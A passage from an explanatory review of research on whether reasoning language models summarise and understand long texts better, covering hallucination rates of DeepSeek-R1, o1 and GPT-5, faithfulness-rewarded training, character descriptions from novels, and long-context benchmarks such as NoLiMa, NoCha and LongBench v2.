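Jin and colleagues then had three LLM judges rank all six models' summaries of 100 SAMSum chats for relevance, consistency, fluency, coherence and overall quality. To turn the rankings into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each ranking as a series of contests between two summaries. It gives every model i a score sᵢ such that the probability of i beating j is

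e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ).

A lead of 0.5, for example, means winning 62% of the contests.

V3 beat R1 on all five criteria, and Qwen2.5-32B scored notably higher than QwQ-32B. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of o1 on relevance and about level with it on everything else. In the comparison with the source, o1 was also the only reasoning model that did about as well as its counterpart.

However, no people rated the summaries. The judges were GPT-4o, V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, the same three non-reasoning models whose summaries were being ranked, so any preference for their own style would have counted against the reasoning models. The prompt also told the judges to rank summaries by how well they matched the human reference. A judge that follows this instruction will penalise an accurate summary for including Katie's relief.

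### What R1 wrote before summarising

R1's chain of thought is readable, so Jin and colleagues could also examine its reasoning about the same 100 chats. GPT-4o, V3 and GPT-4.1 scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Most scores for relevance to the chat and logical validity were 4 or 5. Scores were lower for utility (whether each step contributed something) and depth, which the researchers define as abstraction and integration rather than repetition.

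The chain of thought about the accident is typical of this. The model first retells the chat almost line by line, then writes that the example summaries in the prompt leave out extra details. It lists the accident, the lack of deaths and the reactions as the key elements, but still includes Katie's relief in its draft summary. This is close to the copy-delete strategy of Brown and Day's younger pupils, and a chat of eight short messages needs little more.

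Jin and colleagues suggest that shallow reasoning may explain why reasoning models don't write better summaries. If so, R1 should have written better summaries when its reasoning was deeper, but the correlations between the marks for reasoning and the quality of the summaries were mostly weak and not statistically significant. However, a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 100 short chats with noisy marks.

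### Unfaithful summaries from R1 and o1

Closeness to a reference says little about faithfulness. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a comparison of R1 and V3 on faithfulness, which the company made soon after R1's release in January 2025. Both models summarised the roughly 1,000 articles of Vectara's original leaderboard, and HHEM, the company's own detector, checked the summaries. Vectara also had pairs of LLM judges check them, and repeated the test with o1 and GPT-4o. These are the shares of summaries that each method classed as unfaithful:

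| Checker | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1 scores as less faithful than V3 with both HHEM and the judges, but the two methods give very different gaps. For o1 and GPT-4o, even the order differs. That reversal could be due to chance, because across 1,000 articles the gap between the two models is only about nine summaries with HHEM and about five with each pair of judges.

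HHEM's gap between R1 and V3 is far too large for that. The gap comes from a minority of R1's summaries, since the two models had almost the same median HHEM score (0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3). R1's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 against 0.06, so more of them fell below the cutoff of 0.5.

To find out what was in those summaries, Vectara took 50 articles on which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's, and had five people check both. The results are in Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*:

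| Model | Summaries with unsupported content | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

"Benign" means that the source doesn't support the addition but common knowledge or logic does, so a reader would accept or even welcome it. For example, one source passage named the two hosts of a show called *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary added that the show was South Korean. In another, police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 called the plants cannabis.

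Without the benign additions, the two models are almost level, at 13 and 12. The selection of articles does little to weaken this explanation of HHEM's gap, because articles on which HHEM gave both models the same verdict can't contribute to the gap. R1 seems more prone to adding information from outside the article than to misreading it. Those additions are still errors under the strict definition of faithfulness, and they matter if a reader needs to know what the document itself states.

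The benign additions also help explain why the judges found a smaller gap. On the same 50 articles, a judge with a simple prompt matched the human verdicts on only 14% of R1's summaries, probably because it let most of the benign additions pass. Vectara reports that HHEM matched them on 88% and concludes that its detector is better. However, this comparison makes HHEM look better than it is, because people found unsupported content in 46 of R1's 50 summaries. A checker that flagged every summary would have matched their verdicts 92% of the time. On V3's summaries, HHEM matched the human verdicts on 70% and the simple judge on 63%.

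Vectara sells hallucination detection and correction, so it has an interest in both high error rates and its own detector's reputation. Its researchers have been open elsewhere about the detectors' limits. Tamber and colleagues, whose code Vectara publishes, say they developed FaithJudge because existing detection methods are limited.

### Thinking or training

Vectara also tried to separate the effects of R1's thinking from those of its training. It took the chain of thought that R1 had written about each article, put it into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In another test, it simply told V3 to think step by step. According to HHEM, these were the shares of unfaithful summaries:

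| Model writing the summary | Reasoning | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | None | 3.9% |
| V3 | R1's chain of thought | 3.3% |
| V3 | Its own, step by step | 1.5% |
| R1 | Its own chain of thought | 14.3% |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative comparison. The reasoning is the same in both, but the share of unfaithful summaries is 11 percentage points higher when R1 writes the summary than when V3 does. The difference more likely comes from how R1's training changed its writing than from false claims carried over from its reasoning, because V3 should have copied at least some of those claims too.

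This is only a partial control. V3 read R1's reasoning but did not generate it, and the request for a concise summary may have discouraged additions. Vectara did not test R1 writing a summary without thinking. If R1's hallucination rate stayed near 14% in that condition, thinking would be ruled out as the cause. Vectara also doesn't say whether it removed V3's step-by-step reasoning before scoring the summaries, which could have affected the 1.5% figure.

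Other pairs fit the same explanation. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of the model that Jin and colleagues tested, had a hallucination rate of 16.1% as measured by HHEM, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. For an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate was 1.8% for the thinking version and 1.3% for the non-thinking version. R1, QwQ, o1 and the Gemini model all reason at length before they summarise, yet only R1 and QwQ have a much higher rate than their counterparts. If thinking itself caused unfaithful summaries, the increases should have been more similar. Another reasoning model, o3-mini at high effort, had one of the lowest rates on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* in August 2025, at 0.8%.

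### Why GPT-5 does well in one test and badly in another

By late 2025 the best models on that leaderboard had similar scores, and Vectara replaced it with a harder one. The new test has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects from sports to medicine and law. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for a signal processor.

At the benchmark's launch, the leading reasoning models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro summarised 13.6% of the articles unfaithfully, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. These models aren't matched pairs, so differences in size, developer and training could all account for the gap. The models are from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

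The result for GPT-5 appears to contradict Yuan and Zhang, who found GPT-5 the most faithful of twelve systems, but the two tests differ enough that both results can be right.

Yuan and Zhang compared GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models and with prompting methods that all used GPT-4.1. GPT-5 could be the most faithful of that group and still be less faithful than models from Google or Mistral. Its lead over a plain request to GPT-4.1 was also tiny when the prompt contained no examples.

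The instructions were different too. Both prompts forbid adding anything that isn't in the text, but Vectara's also says "Do not infer" and limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. The earlier summary linking the library's lost visitors to the bus stop would break these rules, even if the inference is sound. The length limit would also have affected GPT-5, whose summaries in Yuan and Zhang's experiment averaged more than 20% of the source's length for five of the eight collections. A model that has to compress more than it normally would may merge more points, which gives it more chances to make mistakes.

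Length also matters because the leaderboard counts a whole summary as unfaithful if the detector catches one unsupported claim. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing such a claim, a five-sentence summary has about a 10% chance of failing and an eight-sentence summary about 15%. A model that writes longer summaries within the limit can therefore rank lower even if its sentences are just as reliable.

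Yuan and Zhang instead averaged AlignScores over all summaries. An average can hide a minority of bad summaries, much as R1 and V3 had nearly the same median HHEM score despite very different failure rates. GPT-5 may also have scored higher on AlignScore because its summaries departed less from the source's wording, on average, than those of any other system in the study, although the margin was small (59.5% against 61.3% for the plain request). Unlike GPT-5, the reasoning models o1, R1 and QwQ-32B all reworded more than their counterparts in Jin and colleagues' study, so heavy rewording isn't a general feature of reasoning models.

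Even the human ratings are compatible with the leaderboard. The students gave GPT-5 an average of 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness. Their guidelines reserved a 5 for summaries with no hallucination, distortion or factual error, and a 4 meant small imprecisions. At least 14% of the ratings must have been below 5 to produce that average, even if all of those were 1, the lowest mark. If the marks were milder, the share must be higher. The model that people rate as the most faithful of five may therefore still make small errors in quite a few summaries, which a strict detector would count against it.

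These results don't show which of these differences matters most. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the same long articles with each of the two prompts, and have people mark the unsupported claims in the summaries.

### Training a model to reason about faithful summaries

If the effects come largely from training, different training might make a reasoning model more faithful. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, tried this with dialogue summaries. They had DeepSeek-V3 write step-by-step reasoning about each dialogue in their training data. They trained a smaller model to imitate the human summaries alone, and then the reasoning and summaries together.

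Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that combined ROUGE, BERTScore, closeness to the length of the reference, and a score based on GPT-4's judgement. Covering the key information made up 40% of that score, picking up what the speakers implied 30%, faithfulness 20% and conciseness 10%. Unlike Vectara's prompt, it rewarded reasonable inference. The researchers describe it as a reward for the reasoning as well as the summary, although the criteria they list refer only to the summary.

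They tested Qwen3 on SAMSum with its thinking switched on and off, and with and without the GPT-4 mark in the reward. To measure faithfulness, they split each summary into single claims and used the public version of HHEM to check what share the dialogue supported:

| Reward during training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, BERTScore and length | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| The same plus the GPT-4 mark | 79.6% | 83.5% |

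Adding the mark to the reward raised faithfulness by 13 points without thinking and 15 points with it. Thinking raised faithfulness by only 2 points without the mark and 4 points with it, so the mark helped several times as much as thinking did. Adding the mark also lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points without thinking and 1 point with it, a small loss if the gain in faithfulness is real.

There is some doubt about the size of the improvement, because the human-written references scored only 75.5% on the same measure, below both versions of the model trained with the mark. The linguists who wrote them may have made some mistakes, but it's hard to believe that a quarter of their claims about short chats were unsupported. The detector, HHEM, probably rejects many sound claims, and training may partly have taught the model to use phrasing that it accepts. The model could only have learned this indirectly,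 since HHEM wasn't part of the reward. A second automatic score, which predicts human preferences, also rose with the mark, from 0.49 to 0.67 with thinking, but Mei and colleagues didn't have people rate the summaries.

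## Describing characters from whole novels with and without reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested thinking on short dialogues, which gave their model little evidence to piece together. Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026), in *Think Before you Write*, tested it on whole novels. They asked Qwen3-8B to describe one character in a single paragraph. They left the model's thinking section empty, let the model fill it with its own reasoning, or filled it with a prepared list of questions and answers about the character.

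Shortening the text doesn't work well for this task, because novels often leave readers to infer what a character is like. One study guide describes Esther Summerson, in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*, as a hesitant narrator who grows more confident. A reader can infer this by comparing her early narration with her later narration. In *BookWorm* (Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller, 2024), copying the first four sentences that mention a character gave a ROUGE-1 score of 20.6, against 30.4 for the best model. The models trained for the paper were better at describing a character's role and personality than events and relationships, which change as the story goes on.

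BookWorm is also the name of their dataset, which pairs 324 older books, mostly novels and plays, with 5,869 character descriptions from study websites. The books average about 98,000 words, and the descriptions average 89. The 2026 experiments also used CroSS, a collection of 126 novels from 2022 and 2023. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) chose recent books for CroSS so that models would be less able to rely on memory. These novels average about 129,000 words, and the descriptions, written by literary experts, average about 295.

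### Three ways to fill the thinking space

Qwen3 writes its thinking between two markers and then gives its answer. To switch thinking off, the software supplies both markers with nothing between them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the developers trained the model on examples with this empty block, so answering without thinking is a normal way for the model to work.

With built-in reasoning, the model writes the text in the reasoning block itself. In a test on BookWorm, it wrote only 270 tokens of reasoning on average, which is very little for a reasoning model. The experiment therefore compares brief reasoning with none, and doesn't test the effect of several thousand tokens.

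For the guided condition, a separate copy of Qwen3-8B reads the text in chunks of about 16,000 tokens. For each chunk, it writes questions about the character, each with an explanation of one or two sentences, an answer of one to four words, and a label (role, relationship, personality, event or other). One question for Barbara Kingsolver's *Demon Copperhead* is about Demon's relationship with Stoner. The answer is "Stepfather", and the explanation adds that Stoner has a significant impact on his life. If the character doesn't appear in a chunk, the model writes "None".

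The software joins these lists and puts them between the thinking markers, so the model that writes the description has both the text and the combined list. These questions are asked before drafting, whereas the revision loops described earlier used questions to find faults in a finished draft. In the SummIt experiments, too, supplying facts before the first draft improved faithfulness more than revising afterwards.

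### Rewarding the right questions

Papoudakis and colleagues tested the question writer before and after reinforcement learning. This training needs a score, but descriptions are hard to score because many different ones can be good. The researchers scored the questions instead, comparing them with question-answer pairs that a model had extracted from the human description.

A judge, again Qwen3-8B, compares the generated pairs with the reference pairs in both directions. Precision P is the share of generated pairs that the reference pairs support, and recall R is the share of reference pairs that the generated pairs support. The reward is their F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). The question writer produces eight lists for each prompt, and training reinforces the ones that score higher.

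Suppose the human description of Anna, a character in an imaginary novel, yields four reference pairs: she is a teacher, Paul is her brother, she is proud, and she sells the family house. The question writer finds her job, her brother and the sale, but also asks about her green coat and her childhood by the sea. The table shows the reward for this list and for three variations:

| List of questions | Precision | Recall | Reward |
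|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| Without the coat | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| With her pride in place of the coat | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |
| Original five plus five more minor details | 3/10 | 3/4 | 0.43 |

The green coat may well be in the novel, but mentioning it lowers the reward because the human writer left it out. The reward therefore trains the model to select what to include as well as to be accurate. Trienes and colleagues found that models were far from experts at this selection.

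Training changed the questions only slightly. The questions' F1 score on the validation books rose from 16.3 to 17.0 out of 100, and the average list grew from 8.6 pairs to 11.1. Even after training, the lists covered only 19% of the reference pairs.

### Results with the long input

The main measure is PRISMA, a fact-based score introduced in *A Modular Approach for Multimodal Summarization of TV Shows* (Mahon and Lapata, 2024). It splits the generated and the human description into single facts and combines precision and recall into an F1 score, as the reward for the questions does. As with the green coat, a true fact that the human writer left out counts as an error.

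A second measure is the share of generated facts that the book supports, regardless of the human description. A third is an F1 score for the overlap in names of people and places between the generated and human descriptions.

In the long-input setting, the model received up to the first 128,000 tokens of each book:

| Books | Thinking space | Fact-based score | Facts the book supports | Shared names |
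|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent novels | Empty | 22.2 | 66.4 | 35.5 |
| Recent novels | Built-in reasoning | 18.1 | 67.0 | 31.2 |
| Recent novels | Guided questions, untrained | 23.7 | 68.6 | 36.8 |
| Recent novels | Guided questions, trained | 23.8 | 68.1 | 36.2 |
| Older books | Empty | 17.0 | 69.3 | 34.9 |
| Older books | Built-in reasoning | 16.9 | 67.2 | 34.2 |
| Older books | Guided questions, untrained | 19.3 | 71.6 | 37.8 |
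| Older books | Guided questions, trained | 19.3 | 70.5 | 37.1 |

Built-in reasoning lowered the fact-based score by about 4 points on recent novels and by 0.1 on older books. Guided questions raised it by 1.5 points on recent novels and 2.3 on older books. All of these changes except the 0.1-point drop are statistically significant. The trained question writer did no better than the untrained one, so the gain here came from using questions, not from training the writer with the F1 reward.

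The recent novels are the better test of reading. Given only a character's name and the book's title, Qwen3-8B scored 12.0 on the older books, about 70% of its score with the text, but only 7.7 on the recent novels. GPT-4.1 mini scored 17.4 on the older books without the text, slightly more than Qwen3-8B scored with it.

128,000 tokens are only about 96,000 words, so the model missed roughly the last quarter of an average recent novel. This probably lowered the scores in every condition, because descriptions often cover how a character ends up.

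The evidence is mixed for Papoudakis and colleagues' conclusion that built-in reasoning makes descriptions less faithful. On older books, the share of facts in the descriptions that the book supports fell by two points. On recent novels, where the fact-based score fell most, that share stayed about the same. The model's claims there seem to have been just as well supported but to have overlapped less with what the human writers chose to mention. Shorter descriptions could also reduce that overlap, but the researchers report lengths only for BookWorm, where descriptions averaged 111 tokens without reasoning and 109 with it.

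Like SummaC, the check against the book compares each fact with only one passage at a time, here of about 1,000 tokens. It may therefore count a sound conclusion drawn from chapters far apart, such as Esther's growing confidence, as unsupported.

Two other results are consistent with the drop seen with built-in reasoning. In the Qwen3 report, all six models tested did worse on average with thinking on in RULER, a set of artificial tasks on long texts. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 89.1 to 84.4. The researchers also tested Gemma 3 12B, which has no special training to reason, on the older books. With the long input, it scored 11.8 without reasoning, 11.2 when told to reason first, and 13.1 with guided questions.

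### Where guided questions bring nothing

The researchers also tried shorter inputs. In two settings, a program selected up to 32,000 tokens of the book, either by searching for the character's name or by finding passages that refer to the character, including by pronoun. In two others, the model worked through the book in chunks of 16,000 tokens. It either described the character from each chunk and merged the results at the end, or kept one description and updated it after every chunk. These are the fact-based scores:

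| Books | Input | Empty | Built-in | Guided, untrained | Guided, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Search for the name | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Older | Passages about the character | 19.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| Older | Chunks, merged at the end | 20.0 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Older | Chunks, updated in turn | 17.6 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| Recent | Passages about the character | 23.1 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

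Built-in reasoning did not raise the score in any setting. Guided questions raised it slightly with the name search, but the gain was statistically significant only after training. With passages about the character, guided questions made no reliable difference on older books after training, and slightly lowered the score on recent novels. They also didn't help with merged chunks, where the trained version scored lower than an empty thinking space.

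Both kinds of reasoning clearly hurt in the setting where the model updates its description one chunk at a time. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the model struggles to reconcile new questions and answers with a half-finished description. Small losses at each update would add up. A book of 130,000 tokens has about eight chunks, so a fact from the first chunk must be kept through seven updates. If each update keeps 95% of the earlier facts, the final description contains 70% of those from the first chunk. If reasoning lowers the rate to 93%, it contains only 60%.

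Merging chunk descriptions without any reasoning gave the best score on the older books, 20.0, compared with 19.3 for guided questions with the long input. The question writer also reads in chunks of 16,000 tokens, so much of its benefit with the long input may come from reading in smaller pieces. Qwen3-8B would plausibly benefit from that, because its developers trained it on texts of up to 32,768 tokens and used other techniques to extend its range, and its RULER score without thinking falls from 96.3 at 4,000 tokens to 77.4 at 128,000. A useful control would put ordinary notes on each chunk into the thinking space instead of questions and answers.

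Reading the book again also takes more computation. At two operations per parameter per token, one pass over 128,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the question writer's pass roughly doubles that. Built-in reasoning of 270 tokens adds only 0.2%. Guided questions therefore used about twice as much computation as built-in reasoning when they outperformed it.

### What the questions gather

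One published example shows what guided questions can add and what they can miss. In Susanna Rowson's eighteenth-century novel *Charlotte Temple*, the officer John Montraville takes Charlotte to America as his mistress. According to the human-written description, his friend Belcour then deceives him and ruins the relationship to have Charlotte for himself.

Without reasoning, the model's description contained 14 facts, and the checker found support for two in the human description. With guided questions, the model's description contained 20 facts, and the checker found support for seven. The new facts included Belcour's friendship with Montraville and Montraville's guilt. But the list of questions includes Montraville's discovery of "Charlotte's infidelity" when he finds her in bed with Belcour. Both the list and the final description treat the affair as real and miss the deception behind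 the scene.

The method may be limited because the question writer handles each chunk separately, so no question can build on an answer from an earlier chunk. The model that writes the description has to draw any conclusion that combines distant chapters. The gains with the long input are therefore better evidence that gathering facts before writing helps than that long chains of inference help.

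The example also shows that the scoring is rough. The checker accepted the claim that Montraville married Julia Franklin, whom the human description never mentions. It rejected the claim that he is a lieutenant in the army, although the description calls him a young officer in the British Army. Mahon and Lapata compared their own checker with people on 520 facts about television episodes and found a correlation of 0.5, not far below the 0.57 between two people. Errors on single facts partly cancel out over many descriptions, but the 2026 study did not have people rate the descriptions.

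To see how much a better list could help, Papoudakis and colleagues also gave the model an oracle trace, made of question-answer pairs extracted from the human description itself. They ran this test on the validation books, using passages about the character:

| Thinking space | Question-answer pairs | Fact-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 15.2 |
| Guided, untrained | 8.6 | 14.5 |
| Guided, untrained, without explanations or labels | 15.5 | 13.7 |
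| Guided, trained | 11.1 | 15.3 |
| Oracle | 7.5 | 44.8 |

The oracle score is only a ceiling, because the list contains the same facts that the checker looks for. It shows that Qwen3-8B can use the right list well, but not that any model could write such a list from the book alone. Two careful readers would also choose different facts. BookWorm seems to have nearly two human descriptions per character on average, so researchers could score one against another to find a more realistic target. Mahon and Lapata did this for television summaries and got about 80, but with a different checker.

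Still, the table suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. The oracle list is the shortest and by far the most useful, while the longest list gave the lowest score. Content and length are harder to separate in the long-input results, because each chunk adds its own questions. In the two printed traces, the first chunk alone yields ten pairs. At about 50 tokens per pair, eight such chunks would produce around 4,000 tokens, many times the length of the built-in reasoning measured on BookWorm.

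## Questions about long texts that word matching cannot answer

Unlike a character description, an answer to a question with one right answer can't lose marks for a difference in choice. But models can still pass many tests of long-text reading without working out what the text means, by following a surface cue, which is a feature such as a shared word that leads to the answer. The best-known test hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text. If the question repeats words from the needle, matching those words is enough to find it.

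### A needle that shares no words with the question

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the words shared between the question and the needle, the sentence the model has to find in the long text. In one example, the needle states that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony, which takes one more step.

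On the full test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and it was one of the best models. The researchers tested reasoning on a harder selection of items. Models prompted for a chain of thought could write up to three sentences, and reasoning models up to 1,536 tokens. These are the percentages of right answers, including some for models released after the paper:

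| Model | Short text | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 98.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 97.1 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
| R1-Distill (Llama 3.3 70B) | 99.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 49.4 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 99.9 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 38.5 |
| o1 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.5 | 47.2 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
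| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 89.5 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 58.5 |

Three sentences of reasoning nearly doubled Llama's accuracy at 16,000 tokens but added only 1.2 points at 32,000. R1-Distill, the same Llama model after DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1's reasoning, did much better still. It beat Llama's direct answers by 33 to 38 points up to 16,000 tokens, but by only 12 points at 32,000.

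Reasoning did not help every model. o1 scored about the same as GPT-4o answering directly at lengths up to 16,000 tokens, and 7 points lower at 32,000. Perhaps GPT-4o could already connect the opera house with Dresden in a single pass, so reasoning would add little. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost nothing from thinking at 4,000 tokens, but gained between 6 and 10 points at greater lengths.

Reasoning may help by restoring the word match that the researchers removed. If a model writes that Dresden's landmarks include the Zwinger palace and the Semper Opera House, its own text shares words with the needle. Models are good at finding matching words, so a model that did this consistently should do almost as well on longer texts. The steep fall in performance suggests that models usually search first and then reason about whatever they have found. The limits on output length also left them little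 room to list landmarks.

An experiment with small models supports the idea that finding the needle is much of the difficulty. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses the question to adjust how the model encodes positions in the text, without adding written reasoning. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, the unmodified model's accuracy fell much less between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, from 86.4% to 77.0%.

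The limit of about 16,000 tokens applies to the models of early 2025. o3 still answered 58.5% of the hard items at 32,000 tokens, nearly twice o1's share, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 58.6%.

### True and false claims about new novels

Yuki's sentence is unrelated to the text around it, but the evidence for a claim about a novel is part of the story and may be spread over many chapters. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a test built from 67 novels. The novels average 127,000 tokens, and almost all were published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each pair containing one true and one false claim about the same event or character. Each model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and earned credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

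Scoring true and false claims in pairs catches answers that are right by luck. In one mystery novel, the narrator hints early on at how the first victim will die. A model found these hints when it judged the true claim about them, but wrote that there were none when it judged the false claim.

GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4%, and no open model beat chance. Human readers judged 97.4% of single claims correctly (148 of 152), which isn't directly comparable to the scores on pairs. On single claims, GPT-4o judged 77.5% of the true ones and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, so its error rate was about nine times the readers'.

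For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader needs in order to judge them. The table shows the commercial models' average accuracy when given the whole book, and GPT-4o's accuracy when a search program gave it 50 excerpts that shared words with the claim. The excerpts made up 17% of a book on average.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
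|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

In both conditions, accuracy was lowest for claims that require the whole book. A claim about how a friendship changed, for example, may depend on a dozen scenes, none of which states the change. Word matching finds single sentences well but can't identify which scenes matter together. Only 15 pairs depended on one or two sentences, so the figures in the first row are rough.

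Claims that depend on one sentence were also much harder than finding a needle. GPT-4 Turbo found every needle in a standard test of 128,000 tokens but judged only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs correctly. The surrounding text hurt some models' performance. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on short-story collections, giving them either the relevant story alone or the whole book. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole book, while the Gemini models' scores dropped little.

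NoCha doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because its main prompt had every model write an explanation before its verdict. This format had worked best in pilot tests. Karpinska and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt without the explanation on four open models, and three of them did slightly better with it. All four scored below chance with both prompts, so they had little comprehension for reasoning to improve.

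*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 language models had "largely conquered" NoCha's public subset. This is weak evidence of better reading, because the subset consists of classic novels, which models may know from memory. The private set of recent books is a better test, although new models may have trained on some of those books too.

### The same model with thinking on and off

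*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of texts. Nearly 100 highly educated people wrote its 503 multiple-choice questions about documents, collections of documents, long dialogues, code and tables, which run from 8,000 to 2 million words. The best model that answered directly, GPT-4o, got 50.1% right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that more inference-time compute helps with long texts.

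People answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, but this is a poor measure of what a careful reader can do, because they had 15 minutes per question, with search tools, for texts that could take days to read. The easy questions are defined as those that people answered correctly within 10 minutes, so people score 100% on them. They scored 25.1% on the hard questions, which is chance level. o1-preview beat people overall because it scored 52.1% on the hard questions, though it scored only 66.8% on the easy ones.

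o1-preview and GPT-4o are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate reasoning. The *LongBench v2* leaderboard has better evidence, because it lists three Qwen3 models with thinking off and with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers without thinking, then with it.

| Model | All texts | Up to 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 words | Over 128,000 words |
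|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 40.4 → 50.1 | 45.6 → 58.3 | 36.7 → 44.1 | 38.9 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8 → 49.2 | 40.6 → 60.0 | 38.1 → 41.1 | 37.0 → 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.6 → 42.5 | 35.0 → 52.0 | 32.1 → 36.0 | 29.6 → 39.8 |

Thinking added about 10 points for all three models. This is the clearest evidence so far that extra reasoning helps a model answer questions about long texts. Thinking lowered Qwen3's scores on RULER, but many of RULER's tasks are mostly a matter of finding matching words, so reasoning can help less there.

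The gain was largest for the shortest texts, but the three groups contain different kinds of question, so length may not be the reason. The models also couldn't read the longest texts in full, because their input limit on the leaderboard is 128,000 tokens and a text of 128,000 words has more tokens than that. Fiction.liveBench, a test described and tracked by the research group Epoch AI, is better at isolating the effect of length. It has 36 questions about 30 stories, and each story is cut to several lengths without losing the key details. Models answer the same questions at every length, so only the amount of surrounding text changes.

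A model can benefit from reasoning first without special training. An instruction to do so raised the score of a later non-reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model from 46.7% to 58.3%, close to the 60.6% of its reasoning version. Other models gained much less or nothing. Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.0% to 30.4%, and Kimi-K2-Instruct, a very large model, fell from 44.9% to 44.3%.

Multiple choice also gives a model four possible answers to reason about, so it can look for evidence for and against each one. When it writes a summary, it has no such list and must first decide what to check. In this respect, the four options resemble the guided questions that improved character descriptions.

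### More passages to connect

If reasoning helps by connecting distant passages, it should help more when a question depends on more of them. In *NOVELHOPQA*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions that each depend on one to four paragraphs from a novel. They chose paragraphs that share keywords and had GPT-4o write a question that needs all of them. They kept only the questions that all seven models could answer from those paragraphs alone, then gave the models excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens containing the same paragraphs.

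| Excerpt and paragraphs needed | GPT-4o | o1 | Lead of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens, one | 90.1% | 92.5% | 2.4 points |
| 64,000 tokens, four | 78.5% | 82.2% | 3.7 points |
| 128,000 tokens, one | 87.0% | 88.8% | 1.8 points |
| 128,000 tokens, four | 74.6% | 78.8% | 4.2 points |

o1's lead does grow with the number of paragraphs, but only slightly. Both models wrote a chain of thought, so this compares a reasoning model with a prompted one, not reasoning with none.

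Both models could answer every question when given only the relevant paragraphs, yet at 128,000 tokens they missed more than a fifth of the questions that needed four paragraphs. They could evidently combine the facts once they had them, but they often failed to find all four paragraphs in a long novel, and o1's additional reasoning recovered only a small part of that loss.

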